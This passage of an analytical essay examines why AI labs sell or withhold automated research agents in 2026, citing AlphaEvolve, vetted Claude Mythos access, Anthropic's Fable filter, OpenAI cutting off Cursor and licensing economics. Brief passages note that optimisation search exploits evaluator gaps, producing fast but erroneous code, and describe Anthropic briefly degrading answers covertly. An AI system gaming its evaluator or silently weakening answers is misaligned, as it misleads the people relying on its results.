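Labs sometimes publish an internal model's results without releasing the model. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The problem is whether the equations that describe fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics.

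OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours, and they generated 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. If every agent ran throughout, the total was 110,000 eight-hour workdays, or 440 years of work for one person working 250 days a year. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the run even if OpenAI sold them the model.

Pistillo and colleagues describe the solution as machine-verified, which means that a computer program has checked that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians still need to confirm that the formal statement the program checked is the same as the original problem, but they can do this without using the model. A published proof therefore gives outsiders much firmer evidence of what an internal model can do than a score on a private benchmark. It does not show how OpenAI trained the model or how many other problems the model failed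 to solve.

Other results reach the public only indirectly. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped improve the software that runs its models for customers, cutting serving costs by 20%. The company can pass on this saving through lower prices, or use the money and the freed chips for more of its own research.

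## What research automation outsiders can buy

To automate research, outsiders can buy a general agent, a specialised agent, or a service that trains a model on their data. They can also run free agent software on a model they rent or download. They can't rent the leading labs' unreleased models. The products they can buy differ mainly in how much of the research the buyer still has to do.

### Agents, training services and free software

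A general agent can help with almost any stage of research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That was twice the price of its Opus models. Customers can use Fable to write code, analyse data or search the literature, but Anthropic restricts its use for cybersecurity, biology and some kinds of AI development.

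Google's AlphaEvolve is more specialised. It tries to improve a program the customer already has. The customer marks which parts of the code may change and writes an evaluator, a script that scores each new version. Google's Gemini models propose new versions, the customer's own computers run and score them, and AlphaEvolve uses the scores to choose what to try next. Google therefore sees the code it has to improve, but the customer can keep the test data private.

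Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve*. Some customers already use it for AI research. The payments company Klarna applied it to one of its largest machine-learning pipelines, and AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of training. The advertising group WPP used it to propose new model designs. Google is selling outsiders a tool that also helps with its own AI development, since it has used AlphaEvolve to improve its next generation of AI chips.

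These results come from Google and its customers, and nobody has checked them independently. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes this and adds that the announcement gave no price. Every success on Google's list involved improving a number, such as speed or forecasting error. Writing a good evaluator takes skill, because the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure. It might produce fast code with errors that the tests miss.

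A buyer who wants a finished model can pay a company to train one. Google Cloud's AutoML service charges $21.25 an hour for each machine used to train a model on tables of data, such as sales records, according to the company's *Agent Platform pricing*. It doesn't charge for failed training runs unless the customer cancelled them. Customers who write their own training code can instead rent a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for about $101 an hour. At that price, giving each of 30,000 automated researchers one GPU for experiments would cost about $9 million a day.

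Some software for automating research is free. OpenEvolve is an open-source program that takes the same approach as AlphaEvolve. In autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model and scores each change on the same measure. Users still have to pay for the chips, and for the model that writes the code changes if it isn't open-weight.

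### Models for vetted customers

Anthropic first offered trusted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which let organisations that maintain important software use the model early to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations. Google builds competing models, so Anthropic did not exclude companies just for being rivals, at least for defensive security work.

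Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Split evenly, that would have come to no more than about $2 million for each organisation. Participants who used up their credits would pay five times the price of Opus 4.8, according to WaveSpeed's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a guide for business buyers. The price of vetted access has since fallen sharply:

| Model | Customers | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
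|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General public | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing participants | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5, at launch | General public | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations | $8 | $40 |

Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, although US export controls temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5. By November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

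Vetted customers may get the same underlying model as the public, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that this is the case for Mythos 5.2, which is limited to vetted customers, and Fable 5.2, which is public. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific research by agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Approval mainly lets customers do cybersecurity and biology work that Fable's safeguards would block.

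OpenAI uses trusted access for GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug discovery. It launched the first model in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved staff in a secure environment. The Decoder reported that use of the model during this trial period did not count against customers' existing credits. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists the drug makers Amgen and Moderna among the early customers. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide and scheduled published prices to take effect on 5 October.

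Approved customers don't all get the same access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and a Research tier for more advanced biology. The newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, is available only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier. Customers in either tier may use the models only for their own work. A drug company can use GPT-Rosalind to look for new treatments, but a start-up can't sell others a research service built on it, so OpenAI keeps control of who uses the model.

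### How well a bought agent does research

Buyers have less evidence about open-ended research than about tasks with a clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not find the answers online, and the papers' authors knew the questions well enough to judge the results in detail.

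Kirgis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and gave it two research questions. One was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a type of model that works with tables differ from the data it learned from. For each question, they provided $3,000 of model credits, GPU time, a computer with internet access and, after an extension, six days to write a paper.

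The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the 12 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand were surprised, because they had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

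But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on changing data 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the reasoning and the writing. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then given up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work.

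Each agent could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its draft. The reviewer raised many of the same problems as the human experts and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They didn't start again, although they had the time and money.

Each rejected paper cost only about $1,000 to $1,250 in model use, less than half of each agent's $3,000 budget. That budget allowed $500 a day, about a fifth of what the median OpenAI researcher was using by October, but a larger one probably wouldn't have helped these two agents, since they left most of it unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also tried the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. This agent found a more realistic dataset but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas.

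Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The original authors had also spent months on their research and used far more GPU time. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

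Labs have also released stronger models since. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 22 percentage points higher than Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science. That is a large improvement, but the model may not be any better at judging when to abandon an idea. An agent that does the engineering for about $1,000 could still be very useful to a buyer with experienced researchers. A buyer with nobody to choose the direction and judge the results would get much less from it.

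Kirgis and colleagues did not use Fable 5 for these tests because Anthropic had deliberately limited its help with advanced AI research.

### Limits on building a competing model

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began to enforce this through the model. The system card, quoted by Interconnects, described safeguards against requests for help with work such as building infrastructure to train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards.

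At first these safeguards were invisible. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the response, for example by altering the customer's prompt or the model's internal processing. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether they were getting the model's best answers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised within about a day and promised to make the safeguards visible.

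Under the new policy, a request that triggers the filter goes to Opus 4.8 instead, according to an Anthropic statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic kept the restriction itself. The it-daily article *AI safety controls become transparent* reports that the company defended it by citing national security and its ban on developing competing systems.

In October 2026, the filter still applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says it covers "a narrow set" of tasks, including systems that spread training across many machines, AI chip design, and low-level code for some unusual chips. Customers pay for a request even if the filter blocks it before Fable produces any output. Anthropic's verification programmes for security and life sciences offer fuller access in those fields, but its Mythos page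 lists no equivalent for AI developers.

Whether a customer breaks the terms depends on what they intend to build, which Anthropic often can't tell from a single request. The filter instead responds to the subject of the request, so it can block a university researcher with no plans to sell a model and miss a competitor who asks only for ordinary programming help. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the boundary between developing frontier language models and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry.

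This still leaves a large market. A bank can use Claude to improve its fraud detection, and a university can use it to study how language models behave. Researchers can also take a blocked question to an Opus model, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their whole project. But a company that wants to build a rival general-purpose model can't openly use Claude to do so, and Fable won't help with some of the hardest engineering involved. Anthropic has therefore partly applied Drexler's distinction between basic AI research and applications. It sells its best public model for most uses but withholds the model's help with the work closest to training a competitor.

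In a post quoted by Goldman, Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier AI research while preventing others from doing the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. This objection is stronger than the complaint about secrecy, because making the filter visible doesn't address it. How much the filter widens Anthropic's lead depends on how much better Fable is than the alternatives at the blocked tasks. Anthropic's rivals have strong models of their own. A small developer without one has more to lose, though it could run free agent software on an open-weight model.

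### OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor

A lab can also refuse to supply a competitor altogether. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models, including OpenAI's. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor's developer, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX was already training a model jointly with Cursor.

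On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, its customer for nearly four years, because of who had bought the company. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for. Cursor would not receive any of OpenAI's future models in the meantime.

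OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. If so, contract terms were not enough to control what a rival did with OpenAI's models.

The decision also suited OpenAI commercially. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that it made model access a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The timing doesn't show which motive mattered more, because the purchase gave OpenAI both a new reason for distrust and a stronger competitor. According to IDC, individual programmers could still use supported OpenAI models inside Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts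 and paying OpenAI directly.

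## Why a lab sells its automated researchers or keeps them

After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI's product was the same, but selling it to Cursor would now help a competitor. Economists have long studied why firms do some work themselves instead of buying it, and why they sometimes sell technology to competitors. Some of their theories suggest that a lab should sell its automated researchers, and others that it should keep them.

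### The cost of contracting for research

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices, then negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Coase thought this mattered most for services that a buyer needs over a long period, because the buyer often can't say in advance what it will want done.

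Research is especially hard to specify in a contract because each result changes what is worth trying next. A company that ordered six months of experiments from an outside firm would have to renegotiate whenever a result changed the plan, which is a reason to do research in-house. Renting an AI agent avoids much of this renegotiation. The contract sets a price per token and some limits on use, and the customer then gives instructions hour by hour, much as an employer does. Contracting is therefore less of an obstacle to selling automated researchers than to selling research by people.

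Coase noticed that a sales tax falls on market transactions but not on the same work done inside a firm, which encourages firms to do more of that work themselves. Safety rules that apply only to released models would give labs a similar reason to keep models in-house.

The economist Oliver Williamson developed Coase's idea by asking how closely an asset is tied to one partner. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009), argued that simple market contracts usually work well for generic assets, which either side could use with someone else. A specific asset loses much of its value outside one relationship, so the two sides come to depend on each other. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and either side may take advantage of the other when something unexpected occurs and the stakes are high. The more the two sides depend on each other, the stronger the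 case for putting both stages of the work inside one firm.

An agent that reads papers and writes code is useful to many kinds of buyers, so a lab can sell it to thousands of customers. The version a lab uses itself can become much more specific to that lab. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes internal systems that can read a company's private code, launch training runs and call on its other AI systems. The company can also keep training such a system on private data, without maintaining the stable versions that outside customers need. An outside buyer with different software would gain little from this work. This gives the lab a reason to keep the adapted version to itself, but not the general model it is built on.

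A small AI developer that builds its research around one lab's agent risks losing access, as Cursor did. Customers who fear this will pay less or keep a second supplier, which makes selling less profitable for the lab.

### Selling access without selling the method

Suppose a lab discovers a training method that halves the cost of building a model. A rival will want to know how the method works before paying for it, but once the lab explains it, the rival no longer needs to pay. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. Even a buyer who pays can pass the information on at almost no cost and destroy the seller's monopoly. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information rather than selling it.

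This is a strong reason for labs to keep their methods to themselves, but it applies much less to renting out a model. A customer can try an automated researcher on a real problem and judge the results while the weights and training methods stay with the lab. Anthropic's practice of selling widely while keeping its methods secret fits this distinction. The protection is incomplete because, as Arrow also pointed out, any productive use of information reveals some of it. For example, a competitor can train its own model on the answers of the one it rents.

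Arrow added that an owner who keeps information may not be able to use it as well as others could. The economist David Teece developed this point in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, arguing that who profits from an innovation depends largely on how easily others can copy it and on who owns the complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and customer support. If copying is hard, an inventor has time to build the assets it lacks, or can license the technology to companies that have them. Otherwise, companies that already have these assets may take most of the profit. EMI, for example, developed the CT scanner but had left that business by the eighth year after the scanner's American launch.

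Teece (2018) observed in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that legal protection is often quite weak for digital businesses. He classed AI as an enabling technology, one that keeps improving and leads to innovations in other industries. Pioneers of such technologies usually capture only a tiny fraction of the value they create.

A lab that rents out a model from its own computers has some protection that doesn't depend on patents. Teece describes a similar arrangement in petrochemicals, where companies license processes that need a special catalyst. Licensees can't work out how to make the catalyst by analysing it, and the owner can stop supplying a licensee that breaks the contract. A lab can likewise cut off a customer, which makes renting out the model safer than giving customers the weights.

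A lab's incentive to sell depends on whether it has the complementary assets an industry requires. Developing a drug requires laboratories, clinical trials and experience with regulators, so an AI lab that lacks these will usually earn more by selling a drug company access to its AI. In AI research, the leading labs already have the chips, data, engineers and customers they need, so they can make full use of an automated researcher themselves. The buyers with the most similar assets are their competitors.

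### Licence revenue against lost profits

Companies do sometimes sell technology to competitors, even when they could exploit it well themselves. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, explained this with two effects. The revenue effect is the money the seller earns from the licence. Rent dissipation is the profit it loses elsewhere because the buyer has become a stronger competitor. The seller gains if:

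licence revenue > rent dissipation

Suppose a single lab has an automated researcher. Selling it would bring in $10 billion a year, but customers would use it to build competing products that cost the lab $15 billion a year in other profits. The lab keeps it. Now suppose two rivals sell equivalent tools:

| Situation | Licence revenue | Rent dissipation | Net gain from selling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
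| Only this lab has the tool | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Two rivals sell equivalents | 6 | 4 | +2 |

In this invented example, revenue falls from 10 to 6 because customers can bargain for a lower price. The loss caused by selling falls further, from 15 to 4, because most customers would otherwise get the same help from a rival. The lab suffers from that new competition whether or not it sells, but selling at least earns it some of the fees. Any extra competition it creates also hurts its rivals, so the lab bears only part of the harm.

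Arora and Fosfuri give a formula that shows how the decision can change with just one competitor. Let π(*N*) be the profit of each firm when *N* similar firms compete. A licence adds one more firm, and the formula assumes that the seller can charge the newcomer all of its profit. The seller's net gain is then:

2π(*N* + 1) − π(*N*)

In a standard textbook model (Cournot competition with a straight-line demand curve), each firm's profit is proportional to 1/(*N* + 1)², where *N* is the number of firms. In suitable units, a monopolist earns 36, two firms earn 16 each, three earn 9 each and four earn 5.76 each. A monopolist that sells a licence earns 16 from its own business and collects 16 from the newcomer. The total of 32 is 4 less than it earned before, so it doesn't sell.

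If one of two competing firms sold a licence, there would be three firms earning 9 each, and the seller would collect both its own profit and the licensee's, for a total of 18 instead of 16. Its rival's profit would drop from 16 to 9. The rival could then raise its profit to 11.52 by selling a licence too, since it would collect the profits of two of the four firms. Both original firms would end up with 11.52, less than the 16 each would have earned if neither had sold.

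Competition can lead labs to sell even when they would all earn more by keeping their tools. Arora and Fosfuri note that this gives technology owners a reason to collude. They also find that research firms with no products license more, because they have no product profits to lose, and that their presence can lead producers to license more too. A start-up such as Autoscience could have this effect on AI labs if its service became good enough to replace theirs. Labs have less reason to sell if their technologies lead to distinctive products, because a customer would then compete mainly with the lab that supplied it.

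In *The Licensing Dilemma*, Fosfuri (2006) tested the theory on 153 large chemical firms and 107 products, using licences from 1986 to 1996. Firms licensed more as the number of potential suppliers rose, but past a certain number they licensed less. One explanation is that too many sellers drive the fee below the cost of making a deal. Firms with a larger share of the product market also licensed less, as the theory predicts. However, these products were mature, and a chemical licensee runs the process in its own plant, whereas most AI customers use a model on the seller's computers.

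The argument for selling also assumes that competitors offer something equivalent. Fosfuri cautions that a firm with a clearly better process might refuse to license it even if others license inferior ones. Like the lone lab in the example, a lab with a large lead has an incentive to withhold its automated researchers, because its customers can't get the same help elsewhere. If leads compound, the lab has even more to lose, because a sale to a rival today could also shrink its later leads.

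Evenly matched labs might still choose not to sell their automated researchers. Fosfuri describes how a few similar producers of acrylic acid technology seemed to have stopped competing to sell licences, without any open agreement. The AI industry also has only a few leading developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic still sell powerful general models.

A lab can treat customers differently. A bank that uses an automated researcher to detect fraud takes little business from the lab, whereas a company building a rival general model might take a lot. Under the licensing model, we would therefore expect labs to sell widely, with exceptions for competitors. This is close to what Anthropic does with Fable's filter and what OpenAI did with Cursor, although both companies gave other reasons, such as security and distrust.

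### How a lab divides its chips

The licensing model leaves out the chip time that an AI lab gives up with each sale. The lab should keep moving chips into research until one more hour of research is worth no more than the sale it gives up:

marginal value of an hour of research = profit from selling that hour

Suppose a lab has 20 million chip-hours a month and can sell each one for a profit of $4. It runs its most promising experiments first, so the first million hours of research are worth $12 each, the next million $11, and so on. The ninth million are worth $4 each and later hours are worth less, so the lab uses nine million hours for research and sells the other 11 million.

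Better automated researchers might make every hour of research worth $3 more to the lab. The lab would then use 12 million hours itself and sell eight million. But outsiders would probably pay more for the better researchers too. If the profit on each hour sold also rose by $3, to $7, the lab would go back to using nine million. Better automated researchers therefore increase the share of hours a lab keeps only if they raise the value of the lab's own research by more than they raise the price outsiders will pay.

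A lab can also buy more chips, but these take time to arrive. Anthropic's accounts link its recent revenue growth to computing capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. The company published these accounts on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the filing to estimate how Anthropic divides its spending on computing:

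| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last category grew from just over half of the total to about two-thirds. It includes training the models that Anthropic later sells. The estimate covers only Anthropic and doesn't separate out the cost of running automated researchers. OpenAI filed its own listing papers confidentially and has postponed the listing until next year.

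Anthropic treats its computing power as one pool for all its work and says that customers consistently want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $6.80 in revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and about $4.50 of that was left after the cost of the computing, partner fees and marketing. Additional sales might have earned less than this average, but if they would have come close to it, Anthropic was giving up large immediate profits to keep its chips on research and training. That makes sense if it expects research and training to bring in even more later, or expects to lose its customers to rivals without them.

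Labs also need revenue from customers to pay for future chips. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times estimate that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $807 billion on chips, computing power and data centres over the next decade, though some of the agreements are conditional. The five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

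Anthropic's computing costs equalled 55% of its revenue in the first half of the year. To pay $103 billion a year for computing at the same ratio, it would need revenue of about $187 billion, or four times its second-quarter rate. It can use investors' money for a while, but a lab that stopped selling would have to persuade investors to pay for almost everything.

Some of Anthropic's investors and suppliers have a reason to want it to keep selling its models, because they would lose business if it stopped. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon and Google own stakes in the company, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it.

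### Keeping a model first and selling it later

A lab can combine both strategies by using a new model alone for a few months and then selling it. At first, the lab may be the only one with such a model, in which case selling it would earn $10 billion a year but reduce the lab's other profits by $15 billion. Once rivals have caught up, selling it would earn $6 billion a year and reduce other profits by $4 billion.

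Suppose both figures change steadily as rivals catch up, and let *s* be the share of the catch-up period that has passed. Revenue from selling is 10 − 4*s*, and the loss is 15 − 11*s*. They are equal when *s* = 5/7, so the lab should release the model after about 71% of the catch-up period.

How long a lab delays selling a model depends on the size of its lead. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026) estimates that open-source competitors can catch up with the best models in 6 to 12 months. With the invented numbers, a lab would keep a model to itself for 4.3 months if its rivals needed 6 months to catch up, and for 8.6 months if they needed 12.

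Releasing a model may also help rivals catch up, since they can use it in their own research or train on its answers, and this gives the lab a reason to wait longer. But a lab that waits misses the months when customers would pay most, and a competitor may sell to them first. The lab can reduce these losses by selling early to a few customers who are unlikely to become rivals.

Safety testing, security work and chip shortages can also delay a release, so a delay doesn't prove that a lab is following this strategy. Abramovitch says that labs are keeping models longer than testing requires but gives no data. The few known cases, such as GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, don't show a clear trend.

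### Whether labs will earn more by using their models

Abramovitch predicted in May 2026 that AI companies would increasingly make money by using their models instead of selling them. He doubted that labs could cut costs without falling behind, or charge much more when customers can switch easily and competitors catch up quickly. He therefore expected labs to start their own businesses, perhaps in drug discovery or financial trading.

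A lab whose model can predict trading prices should probably keep it, because a firm that alone has such a method can keep all the profit. If a second firm gets the same method, the two compete for the same trades and their combined profit shrinks, which is an extreme case of rent dissipation. Most uses of AI are different. One company's use of Claude to write its payroll software doesn't make Claude less useful to another company writing its own.

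Sales in 2026 went much better than the argument suggests. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. In the second quarter, the company made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion after paying for both research and serving customers, according to Hindustan Times. The Indian Express reports that by September, existing customers would be spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier.

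At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic was already earning about $46 billion a year from selling its models. To earn the same from trading, it would have needed almost a quarter of the whole industry's net trading revenue, which Abramovitch estimates at about $200 billion a year. The most successful trading firms earn up to $50 billion by the same measure, according to Abramovitch.

One profitable quarter doesn't settle the question. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and its computing costs will rise steeply as new capacity arrives. And Abramovitch's prediction is about future models, which may be good enough to run whole businesses.

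Stix and colleagues argue that a lab's best systems may be worth more in its own research than as products. Sales figures can't refute this, because the benefits of that research appear later as revenue from better models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to have its AI improve itself, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while its spending on serving paying customers little more than doubled. Even under this plan, Anthropic expects to sell the resulting models.

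Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Without customers, that would pay for its five largest computing deals at their average yearly cost for about 15 months, with nothing left for staff or other suppliers.

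## Research tools that were kept in-house or sold in the past

Long before AI, companies had to decide whether to sell their research tools. Chip makers wrote their own design software, chemical companies guarded their processes, and a hedge fund kept its trading methods secret. Some of these tools became the basis of industries, while others stayed with the company that made them. One of the best-known accounts of how a tool becomes an industry is about machine tools, which are powered machines such as lathes and drills that shape metal.

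### How machine tools became a separate industry

In the early nineteenth century, American textile mills built machinery in their own workshops. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, described how successful workshops began selling machines to other mills and then to makers of other goods, until some firms only built machines.

Specialist toolmakers needed enough customers to survive. Makers of products as different as guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all had to drill, mill and grind metal parts accurately, which Rosenberg called technological convergence. A toolmaker that solved a problem for a gun factory could sell the solution to a sewing-machine factory, so knowledge that one manufacturer might have kept to itself spread through its supplier. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the same idea to computing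 and emphasises the shared pool of knowledge that builds up among competing suppliers.

Later historians have qualified this account. John K. Brown found that customers had so much influence over the design of machine tools and steam engines that builders could not fully standardise them. Thomson points out in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* that many types of firms invented, made and sold machine tools. So a separate industry can develop even if its customers want somewhat different products, but its suppliers then save less through standardisation.

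### Chip-design software

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out a chip, simulate it and find errors before manufacturing. IBM pioneered EDA in the late 1950s. By 1966 its engineers were drawing circuits on screens, using software that checked the drawings and turned them into manufacturing patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*.

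For about two decades, large electronics companies mostly ran their own design tools, though they built some of them on shared software. Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* describes how chip makers each adapted SPICE, a circuit simulator from the University of California, Berkeley, to their own needs. Texas Instruments at one point kept an entire mainframe computer busy with chip simulations.

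Around 1980, Jim Solomon of National Semiconductor planned to develop new design tools for his own group but decided they would cost too much for one company. According to EEJournal, his solution was to start a company funded by several chip makers, which would also be its customers. The company later became part of Cadence, one of today's main electronic design automation (EDA) vendors.

Suppose a set of tools costs $100 million a year to develop. A chip maker with sales of $500 million would have to spend 20% of its revenue to develop them on its own. If ten such companies bought the tools from one vendor at cost, each would spend 2%.

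The number of customers was also growing. Chip factories had begun to manufacture other companies' designs, so many more firms could design their own chips. *Design Automation Technology Roadmap* (2015) says this made demand for commercial tools explode. The industry then developed common formats so that customers could combine tools from different vendors.

The companies that had written their own tools gradually gave up parts of this work. According to EEJournal, Cadence bought Bell Labs' design-automation business in 1998 and IBM's chip-testing software group in 2002, more than 40 years after IBM's first efforts. Anyone could buy the tools, but supply remained concentrated. According to SemiWiki, the leading vendor has about 70% of the market in the largest product categories, and the EDA industry's revenue has stayed at around 2% of the chip industry's for over 25 years.

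### Chemical process designs

A chemical process design sets out the reactions, conditions and equipment a plant needs to make a product in bulk. Early in the chemical industry's history, leading producers used patents and secrecy to keep competitors out, and cartels to control who could license a process.

In the 1940s and 1950s, specialised engineering firms began developing processes and designing plants for other companies. *Implications for Energy Innovation from the chemical industry* (Arora and Gambardella, 2009) examines how these firms helped important innovations to spread. Turning a laboratory discovery into a working plant is a large part of chemical innovation, and the paper traces the skills involved to oil refining. Engineering firms could practise these skills on plants for many customers, while producers built new plants only for themselves.

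The engineering firms made it easier to enter the industry. If an engineering firm sold a process similar to a producer's, the producer could no longer keep out a newcomer just by refusing to license its own. The engineering firms had no chemical sales to lose, so under the licensing model they were more willing to sell.

*The Market for Technology in the Chemical Industry*, which uses data on plants worldwide in the 1980s, argues that patents were key to this market but could not have created it alone. The presence of engineering firms also forced the large producers to change their strategies, and many began licensing their own processes for revenue. The original owners therefore kept some income from their technology but lost much of their control over who could use it.

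### The Medallion fund

Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund company founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, uses computer models to trade stocks, bonds and commodities. Its Medallion fund returned 38.5% a year after fees from the end of 1989 through 2006, according to Bloomberg. At that rate, an investment would have grown to about 250 times its original size if all the profits had stayed in the fund.

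Renaissance never sold its trading methods, but it let outsiders invest in its Medallion fund and share the profits without learning how Renaissance made them. The fund stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, and Fortune (2024) reports that Simons removed outside investors altogether in 2005. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) dates their final payments to 2006.

Simons believed the methods would stop working if the fund grew too large. A large order pushes up the price of whatever the fund is buying, which reduces the profit on every dollar invested. Institutional Investor's *Medallion to become a close knit fund* reports that the company's finance chief, Mark Silber, gave the same reason for closing the fund, and that Renaissance asked its staff to buy out the outside investors.

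By then, Renaissance had little need for other people's money. Medallion's fees eventually reached 5% of assets and 44% of profits. If the fund earned 40% before fees, $100 from an outsider would bring Renaissance about $23, while $100 from its own staff would earn them and the company the full $40. Because the fund's size was limited, once staff had enough savings to fill it, they and the company could earn more by replacing outsiders' money with staff money.

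Medallion was still ahead in 2020, when it gained 76% while the funds that Renaissance offered to the public had double-digit losses. But its gains couldn't compound for long, because Renaissance paid out the profits each year to hold the fund at around $10 billion. A 76% gain on that amount is $7.6 billion, which employees could spend or invest elsewhere but couldn't put back into the same trades.

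### DNA sequencers

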